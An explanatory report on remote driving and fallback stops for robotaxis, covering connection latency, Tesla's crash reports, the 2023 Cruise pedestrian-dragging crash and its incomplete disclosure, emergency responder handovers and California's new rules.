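Hans and Walter allow for a remote driver to take over either when the car has stopped or while it is still moving towards a place it predicts it can't handle. The driver can study the scene for as long as necessary if the car is stopped, but has limited time to understand it if the car is moving. A moving handover keeps traffic flowing and works best for difficulties that recur at known places, where the car can request help early.

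The delay varies a good deal between companies. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected these figures for one-way delay in 2026.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, American staff | 150 ms | Not stated |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to person, 80 ms back | Not stated |
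| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Tesla's figure matters most, because its staff actually drive, and it is missing.

During a 300 ms delay, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph (4.47 metres per second) and 4.2 metres at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second). A remote driver experiences the sum of the delays in both directions. The next table applies some of the companies' connections to driving, although these companies do not use them for that.

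| Total delay | Distance at 10 mph | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ms (Waymo, American staff, both ways) | 1.3 m | 4.2 m |
| 380 ms (Motional, both ways) | 1.7 m | 5.3 m |
| 500 ms (Waymo, overseas staff, both ways) | 2.2 m | 6.9 m |
| 1 second (May Mobility's worst case, both ways) | 4.5 m | 13.9 m |

In an emergency stop, the remote driver's reaction time usually adds more to the stopping distance than network latency does. Suppose the driver takes one second to react, total latency is 300 ms and the car brakes at 4 m/s². From 10 mph, the car stops in about 8.3 metres, of which latency accounts for 1.3. From 50 km/h, it stops in about 42 metres, of which latency accounts for 4.2.

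Lag affects steering more because steering depends on constant small corrections. A driver who sees the effect of each correction late tends to turn too far and then has to turn back. MacKenzie and Ware measured a simple version of this problem in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (1993), where people moved a pointer to a target on a screen. With a lag of 225 ms, they took 64% longer and made about three times as many errors as they did with almost no lag. The percentages will not carry over to driving, because a car does not respond like a pointer, but both tasks rely on watching the result of one's own movements.

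In *Teleoperation* (2019), Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues tested remote driving in a simulator and found that latency made people drive worse. Senator Markey's office cites the study when it states that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. That figure is better understood as a warning than as a threshold, because a delay that is harmless in an empty car park may be dangerous beside cyclists. A changing delay is also harder to allow for than a steady one.

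A designer can make the speed limit depend on the connection's delay. If the car may travel at most 1.3 metres during the total delay, it can go 10 mph at 300 ms but only 3 mph at one second. The car would measure the delay continuously and lower its own limit when the delay grows, because a remote driver watching smooth video can't easily tell how old it is.

### What Tesla's crash reports establish

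American companies have to report certain crashes of automated vehicles under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. For almost a year, Tesla blacked out the narrative in every report it filed on its robotaxis. It released the text in May 2026, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* describes the crashes, which happened between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the Tesla.

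Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, sorts the same reports by cause. Third parties account for eight of the crashes, mostly drivers or riders who ran into a stopped Tesla. In seven, the car touched something while its own system was driving, and in the other two a remote operator was in control.

The seven crashes that happened while the car was driving itself are the relevant test of the safety monitor. The cars hit a metal chain at 6 mph, a trailer hitch at 18 mph, a parked tow truck at 4 mph and, in reverse, a wooden pole at 1 mph. Two more touched kerbs, one of them after a puncture, and one hit a dog that had run into a junction. No narrative describes a monitor braking or steering before the contact. Having someone on board did not prevent these crashes, but the narratives don't establish why. A monitor facing forward may never have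 seen the pole, and few drivers could have avoided the dog.

Some monitors may not have been able to take over in the ordinary way. Engadget reported that the monitors in the two remote-control crashes were behind the wheel, but the crash narratives don't include where they sat. Someone in the passenger seat may be able to demand a stop but cannot steer in time to miss a trailer hitch. Tesla's monitors should therefore count as safety drivers only where the record shows that they sat at the controls.

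Crash reports also omit every intervention that prevented a crash, such as a monitor braking in time. Electrek observed that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but the same would be true of any company's crash reports.

By September 2026, the total had grown to 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes, according to Motorhead, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly two million miles by then. A fair comparison between the two groups would need the mileage of the supervised cars and a way to exclude crashes that other drivers caused.

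According to the narratives, a remote operator was driving in five crashes, yet Tesla recorded its driving system as engaged in each. NHTSA's counting method helps explain this. In an analysis of 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025, NHTSA's Espeland (2026) included any crash in which the system had been engaged during the preceding 30 seconds, which is more than long enough for a person to take over and hit a fence.

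The fence, barricade and tree stump crashes all began from a standstill, so the operators had no need to rush, and in each the car hit a stationary object. This suggests that the operators did not understand what was around the car. Latency may have contributed to the fence and barricade crashes. At 9 mph, the speed of the barricade crash, a car travels 1.2 metres in 300 ms. Latency explains very little of the tree stump crash in Houston, where the car was moving at 2 mph and would have covered 27 centimetres in that time. The car was already on a grassy slope, and a technician on foot could have walked round it to look for obstacles.

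Electrek lists a minor injury in the fence crash, despite the low speed. A monitor was on board in both the fence and barricade crashes, so two people could watch the car each time. It is unclear from the narratives whether either monitor tried to intervene after the remote operator took control. A monitor who has just asked for help could easily assume that the remote operator can see the kerb, much as Uber assumed that its operator was watching the road. Tesla could reduce this risk by telling monitors that they remain responsible for stopping the car during a remote takeover, and by giving them a control that always overrides the remote operator.

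Five of 43 crashes is about 12%, a large share for something Tesla describes as a last resort and caps at 10 mph. If remote operators drove 1% of the miles, an invented figure, their crash rate per mile would be about 13 times that of the rest of the driving. A rate that high would show that remote driving is among the riskiest things the fleet does, and that sending someone to the car may be worth the wait, at least where the car has conventional controls. It would not show that remote operators drive worse than Tesla's software, because they take over only where the software can't continue.

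### Where the link can fail safely

Every remote driver will eventually lose the connection. A company can use several mobile networks at once, but it does not own the masts and cannot stop other users from crowding them. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) find that the car's usual response to a lost connection is weak.

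In one example, a car reaches a construction site outside its operating domain and calls a remote operator, who guides it between the cones until the link fails halfway through. The car called for help because its own driving system was not designed for construction sites, and nobody has shown that this system can stop safely in one either. If it took over as the backup, it might run into workers or brake so hard that the vehicle behind hits it.

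Braking in a straight line is not a good enough fallback. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its link on a city street with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that braking in a straight line was unsafe under their assumptions. In its guide to remote operation, BSI also describes a straight stop as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre" in many situations.

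If two vehicles are travelling one second apart at 50 km/h and both brake at 4 m/s², the second stops just in time when its driver reacts in one second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds, the second vehicle hits the first at a closing speed of about 13 mph. Many people would take that long when the car in front stops for no visible reason.

Brettin and colleagues therefore propose an operating domain for remote operation, which includes both remote driving and remote assistance. A person would be allowed to operate the car remotely only where the car could bring itself to a minimal risk condition without the link. This domain can include conditions in which the car can't drive itself, because stopping is easier than completing a trip. In one example, a car can drive itself on a motorway in dry weather, and a separate system can stop it safely in rain but not in snow. A remote operator could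 then take over when it starts to rain, but the car should not be on the motorway once snow is likely.

This means a company has to prove that the car can stop without a connection, instead of proving that the connection will hold, which Brettin and colleagues consider close to impossible. A dropped connection then interrupts the trip without creating a danger that nobody has planned for. The company would still measure network coverage, since a car that stops every few minutes is useless and frustrates the drivers behind it.

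Other researchers have suggested less demanding solutions. One is to plan routes only through areas with a strong signal and reduce speed where it weakens. This makes a lost connection less likely but doesn't address what happens after one. Another, the "free corridor", requires the remote driver to always keep enough clear road ahead for the car to brake. This protects whatever is in front of the car but not the vehicle behind it.

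Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has a drawback. Companies often present remote driving as a way to get a car through any place its software cannot handle. The proposal would rule out that use, because the car must be able to stop safely on its own wherever a person drives it remotely. The stopping system would amount to Level 4 automation, since no human is available to back it up, and many companies turned to remote driving to avoid having to build such a system.

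Whether the idea is practical depends on how much easier it is for the car to stop than to drive. Stopping is probably much easier for a few seconds in a construction site, because the car has to detect workers and vehicles and find a clear stretch to brake in, but does not have to work out which lane the cones have closed. However, the paper offers only a concept and an example, and reports no built system or tests. One of its four authors, Hans, is from the remote-driving company Vay. The proposal would restrict where such a company can operate but free it from having to guarantee its network, so this interest could bias the argument in either direction.

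The remote driver might also take the car outside its permitted operating limits without noticing. Rain can turn to snow during a takeover, and a driver concentrating on the next junction may not realise that this affects the car's ability to stop. The car should therefore monitor the limits itself and begin its stop while it still can. Brettin and colleagues would consider exceptions for emergencies, such as when someone is in immediate danger and leaving the car where it is may be worse than driving it without a backup.

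At Tesla's 10 mph limit, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in 2.5 metres, which would usually be safe in a quiet dead-end street but not halfway across a railway line. Tesla requires a good connection at the start of the manoeuvre, but the connection could still fail on the tracks. The "drive" row of an authority table therefore needs a further precondition on where a remote person may move the car, based on what would happen if that person's screen went blank.

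## Stopping safely when no one can proceed

A self-driving car usually stops when a checker rejects every path, its connection drops or nobody answers its request for help. Where it stops matters a great deal, but if some of its equipment has just failed, it may have only a second or two to choose the place.

### Choosing where to stop

A car that cannot finish its trip can stop in its lane, pull over to the shoulder or kerb, clear a junction before it stops, or drive on to somewhere safer, such as a car park or the next motorway exit. Driving on usually gets the car to a better place to stop, but more of its equipment has to keep working.

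In a filing with California regulators, the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) described how its cars responded to increasingly serious faults. A car with a minor fault finished its shift. With a more serious fault, it finished the trip under tighter limits and went back for repair. If the fault threatened its ability to drive, it pulled over. If it lost part of its main driving system, a backup slowed it gradually and steered it out of places such as junctions. If it lost the main system completely, it braked quickly in its lane.

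The ranking depends only on the state of the car. This is sensible up to a point, because a car that cannot see or steer reliably should not change lanes. But the choice should also take into account the traffic behind, the nearest shoulder, any junction or railway line under the car, the people nearby, anything the car has hit and the expected wait for a recovery crew. Brettin and colleagues argue that stopping without analysing the surroundings does not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if the car ends up in a stable stop.

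A simple sum shows how these inputs combine:

$$R = m + sT$$

Here $R$ is roughly the total chance of a serious crash, $m$ is the chance of one on the way to the stopping place, $s$ is the chance per minute while the car stands there, and $T$ is the number of minutes before someone moves it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car stops on a motorway and waits 20 minutes for help. Braking in its lane carries a risk of 1 in 100,000, and each minute there adds 1 in 10,000, for a total of about 1 in 500. Pulling over to the shoulder carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, but each minute there adds only 1 in 200,000, so the total is about 1 in 5,000 and the shoulder is much safer. If a failed sensor makes pulling over 30 times as dangerous, the shoulder total rises to about 1 in 320, and the car should stop in its lane.

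The table gives an example ranking for three places, assuming that the car has not hit anyone.

| Place | Best option | Next best | Last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Drive to the next exit or refuge, if steering, brakes and sensors all work | Stop on the shoulder, as far from traffic as possible | Slow gradually and stop in the lane with hazard lights on |
| Junction | Stop before entering | If already inside, drive through and stop at the kerb beyond | Stop inside, if the path is blocked or the car cannot steer |
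| Railway crossing | Wait before the tracks until there is room for the whole car on the far side | If already on the tracks, drive clear, in reverse if necessary | Stop on the tracks, open the doors, tell passengers to leave and alert the railway |

On a motorway, a driver at 70 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 129 metres to stop, so a stopped car in the lane depends on every approaching driver noticing it from at least that far away. In a junction, a car at 15 mph can cover the last 20 metres in three seconds, while braking would stop it in less than two but leave it across the path of other traffic. Stopping on a railway crossing is the most clearly dangerous, since a train cannot steer round the car and may need more than a kilometre to stop.

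It is less clear which part of the car should carry out the stop. Brettin and colleagues report that the international standard ISO 23793-1 makes stopping a function of the driving system, but they propose a dedicated system instead. A dedicated system seems better when the driving system has failed, but it needs enough sensing of its own to distinguish a shoulder from a cycle lane.

### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

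A collision changes the ranking, because the space around and under the car may no longer be empty. After a crash in San Francisco, Cruise commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent and a legal review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise's filing includes both reports. Cruise redacted parts of Exponent's, but the reports still contain much that is damaging to the company.

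At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light at 5th and Market Streets. After the light turned green, a woman entered the far crosswalk against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking, throwing her into the Cruise car's path, and then fled.

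The table combines Exponent's timings with those for Cruise's remote centre in Arizona. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the Arizona timings from both reports.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Car | Remote centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 s before | Travels at 18.4 mph as she lands about 6.5 m ahead | Not watching |
| 0.25 s before | Sends commands to brake and steer | Not watching |
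| 0 s | Hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact | Not watching |
| 0.23 s after | Runs over her with its left front wheel | Not watching |
| 1.78 s after | Stops | Receives a three-second clip of the collision "within seconds" |
| 1.83 s after | Sets off again to pull over | |
| 3.8 s after | Spins a front wheel because her body resists the movement | |
| By 5 s after | Still moving | Has live video and sound |
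| 5.8 s after | Starts to stop because its wheel speeds do not match | Connected |
| 8.8 s after | Comes to rest with her under the rear | Connected |

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian, and that a human driver probably could not have. Koopman uses Exponent's figures to argue that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane. The car had also more than doubled its speed while she was crossing in front of it, because its software predicted that she would be out of its way before it arrived.

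The second movement is much harder to defend. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Its collision software used the position of nearby objects just before the impact to work out which side of the car had been hit. By then she was so low and so close that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

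The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but it treated this collision as a side impact and looked for a place to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map marked the lane's edge wrongly, so the software rejected the spot. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, later told colleagues that the cars could travel up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

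Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed, so a system that monitored only the health of the car's components would have detected no problem. The software treated everything except vehicles and large objects as a vulnerable person, so it did not need to recognise the object as a pedestrian. Its decisive error was misjudging where the pedestrian was. Cruise confirmed in its recall filing, which NHTSA published, that the car's response depended on the location of the impact, and that the problem could arise when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path.

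A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on.

### What remote staff could see and do

The car did not need anyone's approval to pull over, and it began doing so before anyone was connected. According to an interviewer's notes, one remote operator saw the "ped flung onto hood of AV" and heard the bumps, while another saw that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator to confirm this.

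A remote stop button would have helped little. An operator who connected five seconds after the impact had less than four seconds left before the car stopped, and would have used most of that time working out what had happened. The remote staff could have prevented the dragging only if the car had needed their approval to move.

They might not have refused. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, the remote centre had described the crash as a "minor collision". A Cruise engineer planned to tell NHTSA that a pull-over was the permitted response to such a collision. But the car had set off almost immediately, so no human assessment could have caused the movement.

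Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander's call reached dispatchers about two minutes after the crash. Emergency crews arrived six minutes later and used the car's communication link to tell the remote staff to keep it still, which was by then the main help the remote centre could give.

### The incomplete disclosure

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems interrupted the video in several meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to NHTSA or to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The company also kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after senior communications staff learned that this was false.

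Federal rules required Cruise to describe in writing what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the second movement out of its first report to NHTSA and said in its ten-day update that there was nothing new. It included the dragging in its third report, after General Motors pressed for a fuller review. By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because of the omission.

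Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead them. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators. Stanford CIS notes that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions, which makes it harder to tell how the third report came to include the dragging.

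Cruise's later admission that it submitted a false report is stronger evidence. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $500,000. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the agreement would last three years. A separate settlement with California's Public Utilities Commission cost Cruise $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

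The disclosure also mattered for safety because regulators could not question a manoeuvre they did not know about. On October 3, Cruise's engineers asked whether the company should ground its cars until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* dates the pause of the driverless fleet to October 26. The recall followed on November 7 and covered 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's summary of the defect, their software could wrongly move a car to the roadside after a crash.

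### When the stop itself causes harm

Cruise's robotaxis had repeatedly blocked traffic and emergency crews in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of these incidents may have encouraged the company to make its cars pull over so readily.

In *When Stopping Fails* (2026), Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues argue that developers rely too much on stopping. They list 11 incidents, five from a California Assembly hearing in April 2024 and the rest from news reports and public filings. They attribute each incident to a failure of perception, planning or control, or to two of these, and count seven involving control, six involving planning and five involving perception.

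Several of the incidents fit their argument well. Some robotaxis stopped in travel lanes and held up buses and trams. Others pulled over during a storm in Austin and partly blocked a ramp. In both cases the cars reduced their own risk but passed some of it on to other people. Tandon and colleagues also find that cars often failed to recognise or obey someone directing traffic.

But the list mixes different problems. One of the vehicles is a food delivery robot. In three other cases, cars caused harm by moving: one drove through an emergency scene into downed wires, another drove away from police officers, and the Cruise car dragged the woman. Tandon and colleagues attribute the harm in what appears to be the Cruise crash to a "sudden stop". Exponent's timeline contradicts this, since the car would not have dragged her if it had stayed stopped.

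They acknowledge that the sample is small and incomplete but say they aimed to make it representative. Readers cannot check this because they do not explain how they chose the incidents. Readers also cannot tell from the list how often stops cause harm, because it leaves out stops that caused no trouble or prevented a crash. A fleet operator could fill this gap by recording the reason, place and duration of every unplanned stop, and whom it delayed.

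Tandon and colleagues propose cars that understand gestures and spoken instructions, use digital data about roadworks and kerbs, and get more help from remote staff. They cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, but only in controlled conditions. Kerb data could help a car choose a better stopping place, though the cited datasets update about once a quarter and would miss scaffolding put up since the last update. Their most useful suggestion is that the car should estimate how confident it is about an instruction and about who gave it, and plan accordingly, but neither this nor their other proposals would detect a person under the car.

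### Staying put or clearing the lane

After a collision, the car has to weigh the danger of waiting against the chance that moving will injure someone. If both outcomes would be equally serious, it should move at once only if:

$$p < s\,t$$

Here $p$ is the chance that someone is under the car or touching it, $s$ is again the chance of a serious crash per minute that the car stands still, and $t$ is the number of minutes the car would wait for a person to check.

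Suppose the risk of staying stopped on a city street is 1 in 100,000 per minute and checking under the car takes one minute. The car should then move without a check only if the chance that someone is under it is below 1 in 100,000. In a motorway lane, with the earlier figure of 1 in 10,000 per minute, the threshold is ten times higher. A car that has just hit a pedestrian cannot meet either threshold, but a car bumped from behind by another vehicle on an empty motorway might meet both.

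There is therefore a strong case for clearing the lane after a minor collision between vehicles on a fast road, but a weak one after any contact with a person. Cruise's software based its response on which side of the car the person had hit, which is a poor test because someone who falls beside a car can still end up under its wheels. A safer rule would keep the car still after contact on any side with anything it cannot confidently identify as a vehicle.

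Such a rule usually causes little delay if remote staff can connect quickly. Cruise's had live video within five seconds, so waiting for them would barely have held up traffic. Koopman also recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision, even when there is public pressure to keep roads clear. The delay becomes serious when remote staff cannot tell whether the car is clear and someone has to travel to it. A blocked lane may then delay an ambulance, but the emergency crew can at least look under the car before anyone moves it.

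An approaching train or a fire in the car justifies an exception, because staying still could kill the people inside as well as anyone trapped underneath. The car should still move no further than it must. The designer should write these exceptions down in advance instead of leaving them to a general estimate of risk.

### When a stopped car may move again

An authority table needs separate rows for moving again after different kinds of stop, because a "proceed" command that is routine behind a delivery truck could kill someone after a collision.

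| Reason for the stop | Who may release the car | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear scene, no contact | The car or a remote assistant | A fresh check of the path |
| Fault in the car | A remote technician | A passed test of every part the next movement needs |
| Contact with another vehicle | A senior remote assistant | A replay of the impact, a live view all round, and everyone seen nearby accounted for |
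| Contact with a person or an unidentified object | Someone at the scene, with a remote assistant's agreement | A physical look under and around the car, and permission from any emergency crew |
| Unexpected resistance while moving | Someone at the scene, with a remote assistant's agreement | The same physical check |

Koopman says a car should move after a collision only if the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, is unambiguous. A simple first test is to check the tracking data for anyone the car has lost track of. Cruise's software began tracking the woman 38 seconds before the impact and then lost her. If the software loses track of a person just before or during a collision, it should treat that person as being under the car or against it until someone finds them.

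The car must also distinguish between confirming that the ground is empty and failing to detect anything. Roof-mounted lidar cannot detect objects directly beneath the car, so a lack of detections there does not show that the space is clear. Cameras under the body could help, but mud, darkness or a torn cable could leave them without a usable image, in which case the car should stay still. If the car has no such cameras, a person has to look underneath it.

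The remote assistant needs a recording that runs from several seconds before the impact to the present. The first clip from the Cruise car covered only the collision, and a 14-second video that followed about three minutes later also left out the dragging, so neither would have shown an assistant that the car had moved. The approval also needs to expire quickly, even more so than at an ordinary stop, because bystanders often crouch beside a car to help someone who is hurt.

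Even an approved movement should begin at walking pace, with the car ready to brake firmly at the first unexpected resistance. The Cruise car's wheel spun 3.8 seconds after the impact, but the car took another five seconds to stop. Braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it from 7.7 mph in less than one second.

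## Giving control to police, firefighters and passengers

A firefighter beside a stopped robotaxi may be the best judge of whether it should move, but usually needs the operator's help to move it. The operator has to work out within seconds who is asking and whether to agree.

### What someone at the scene can do

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) for its Jaguar cars describes several ways police and fire crews can intervene. The table also includes the passenger's options and shows what check, if any, each person must pass.

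| Action | What should happen | Check on the person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Call the hotline, or scan a QR code near the side mirrors | A specialist answers, and can confirm that the car will stay stopped or unlock it | Caller gives name, agency, and the car's number plate or location |
| Press a button on the steering wheel | Remote staff call into the car | Staff ask who is speaking |
| Gesture, or use lights and sirens | The car yields, pulls over or follows the instruction | The car's sensors judge by appearance, lights and sound |
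| Open a door | The car will not drive itself | None |
| Drive the car away | Staff authorise manual mode | Name and agency, plus proof of identity if staff request it |
| Passenger contacts support or 911 | Staff may speak to the rider through the car | None |
| Passenger presses a pull-over control, where fitted | The software looks for a safe place to stop | Presence in the car |

Waymo calls the steering-wheel buttons "disengage buttons", but pressing one only starts a call. The driving system keeps control of the vehicle until remote staff authorise manual mode, and the officer can confirm the change by trying to shift gear. An officer in a hurry could easily lose several seconds by pressing the button and expecting to be able to steer immediately.

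Anyone who can open a door can stop the Jaguar from driving itself, but only Waymo's staff can let someone else drive it. This is sensible because a prankster who opens a door only holds up traffic, while a thief with manual control could drive off in a two-tonne car. If the doors are locked, responders can break a window or call Waymo to unlock them. The guide advises them to keep a door open until someone has switched the car off or cut its 12-volt supply, and to chock the wheels, since the car can roll even when its software is not driving.

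Gestures are the hardest commands to verify, because the car may have to respond before anyone at the operator is watching. Waymo's November 2026 recall covered failures to obey police hand signals. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a related failure on a California freeway, where a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling road block, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The officers contained the car, but road workers further on may have believed the freeway was clear.

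Hogan also asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. A designer could have the car obey a "stop" signal from almost anyone, since a road worker or a bystander at a crash may have a good reason for it. The car would enter a junction on red only if it had strong evidence that the person was an official, and it would still check for crossing traffic. Because a robber could also signal a car to stop, a remote assistant should look at any such stop that lasts more than a few seconds.

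### Two minutes in Austin

A handover can take a long time even when the officer knows the procedure, as it did at the Austin shooting of March 2026. A Waymo car attempting a U-turn had stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it. Axios gives approximate timings from a bystander's video.

| Time from the start of the video | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car is blocking the road, and bystanders shout at it to move |
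| About 30 s | A police officer arrives and scans the QR code with a phone |
| About 60 s | The officer gets into the front seat |
| Nearly 2 min | The officer, in contact with Waymo, has disengaged the driving system and driven the car to a parking garage |

Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes, so the video may leave out up to a minute of it. The ambulance crew looked for another route, and police said there were no serious consequences.

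About half of the recorded time passed after the officer got into the car. Some of that was spent on the short drive to the garage, but Waymo could probably have saved part of the rest by authorising manual mode while the officer was still getting in, since the QR code had already put the officer in contact with Waymo. The first 30 seconds might also have been avoidable. A car that blocks an emergency vehicle with its siren on could alert the senior response team immediately, so that someone is ready to unlock the door when an officer reaches it.

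Austin was a fairly favourable case, with a trained officer, a working phone and a specialist who answered quickly. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports that a deputy constable had to drive away an empty Waymo car that was blocking crews after a fatal gas explosion. A handover near Redwood City, California, was much slower. In August 2025, a driverless car became stranded close to a grass fire, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office. Operators have to plan for cases like this, even though Cortese was promoting a bill on the subject and had a reason to pick a bad example.

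### California's rules on emergency contact

Since July 1, 2026, California has required companies that run cars without a human operator on board to meet several duties, set out in section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces:

- The company must staff a free emergency telephone line whenever its cars are on public roads, and answer calls within 30 seconds.
- Each car must have a two-way voice device through which an official standing nearby can reach a remote person within 30 seconds.
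- The remote person must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
- If the car has an override that lets someone on the spot move it, the company must give police and firefighters access in an emergency and train them to use it.

The DMV cannot renew or expand a company's permit unless the company certifies that it complies. Most vehicles over 10,000 pounds are exempt from the voice device and override requirements, but their operators still need the telephone line.

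The third duty lists three powers joined by "or", so a company could argue that it complies if its staff can only immobilise the car. That power alone would be useless to an ambulance crew stuck behind the car. The legislature probably wanted staff to have whichever power the emergency calls for, so a designer should provide all three.

The override duty also names only police and firefighters. A paramedic who is not a firefighter can call the company and direct its staff but has no explicit right to the override, even though the people who most needed a clear road in Austin were in an ambulance.

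The 30-second limit applies only to answering the call. The Austin officer was in the car about half a minute after scanning the code, so Waymo's response would probably have met the limit even though the car blocked the street for two minutes. The limit instead addresses long waits on calls, such as those during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and waited 53 minutes on one call, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026).

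New DMV rules should produce better data on the total delay. Companies must report each time a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), each report must include how many minutes passed before a human drove the car, what the company tried first, and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on railway tracks. These reports would let a reviewer compare the slowest handovers as well as the average ones.

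In California, companies must also update their plans every year for dealing with emergency crews, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that the plans must explain how to remove the vehicle from the road. California's rules also let officials order a whole fleet out of an area, and Texas now requires emergency response plans too, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

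Cortese's bill became law in September 2026 and takes effect in July 2028. It requires companies to send a local technician when emergency officials request one. If a car then blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, the company can be fined up to $10,000, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Thirty minutes is a long time for someone waiting for an ambulance, but the technician may have to cross a congested city to reach the car.

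### Cars that nobody on board can drive

The Austin officer used a steering wheel to solve the problem, but some newer robotaxis do not have one. On July 30, 2026, federal regulators cleared Zoox to charge for rides in a vehicle with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel, once the company also has state and local approval. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that a rule NHTSA proposed in June to allow robotaxis without brake pedals was still pending at the end of July.

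NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, argued that a vehicle that drives itself doesn't really need a steering wheel. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had provided no data to support its safety promises. Morrison's point is reasonable while the vehicle is driving itself, but the officer in Austin needed the wheel because the car had stopped driving itself.

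If a vehicle has no manual controls, police and firefighters have to rely on remote staff to move it. Tesla's remote staff can drive the car themselves, but Zoox's can only give advice, so a Zoox robotaxi will leave the scene only if its driving system is working and accepts the advice. If that system has failed, or keeps rejecting every path because a crowd surrounds the vehicle, neither the people at the scene nor the remote staff can drive it away.

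An early version of Cortese's bill would have required a manual override in every driverless commercial vehicle. The committee warned in its analysis that federal law might prevent a state from requiring this design. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the final law instead applies to companies whose commercial vehicles lack manual controls. From July 2028, their remote staff must be able to make the vehicle move as directed, switch it off and keep it still, or put it in neutral so that officials can move it. The word "or" is ambiguous here in the same way as in the 2026 rules.

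Shifting into neutral is a useful fallback because it does not rely on the driving system, but if the vehicle has no brake pedal, a crew pushing it down even a slight slope has no way to stop it. Designers could add a control that releases the brakes only while someone holds it, so the vehicle stops as soon as that person lets go.

Emergency crews also have to learn another procedure for each new design. Waymo has trained more than 35,000 first responders at over 150 agencies, but it publishes separate guides for its Jaguar and its newer Ojai vehicle. Officers may also encounter a Zoox or a Tesla. Under Cortese's law, California's police training commission is to write uniform guidelines for companies' training. Giving every robotaxi the same emergency control in the same place would help even more.

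### When a passenger asks to stop

A pull-over control lets the software choose where to stop. This is usually right, because the passenger may not know that a cyclist is alongside or that a truck is close behind. A car travelling at 30 mph covers about 400 metres if it takes 30 seconds to find a space. Someone who feels slightly sick or has entered the wrong address can wait that long.

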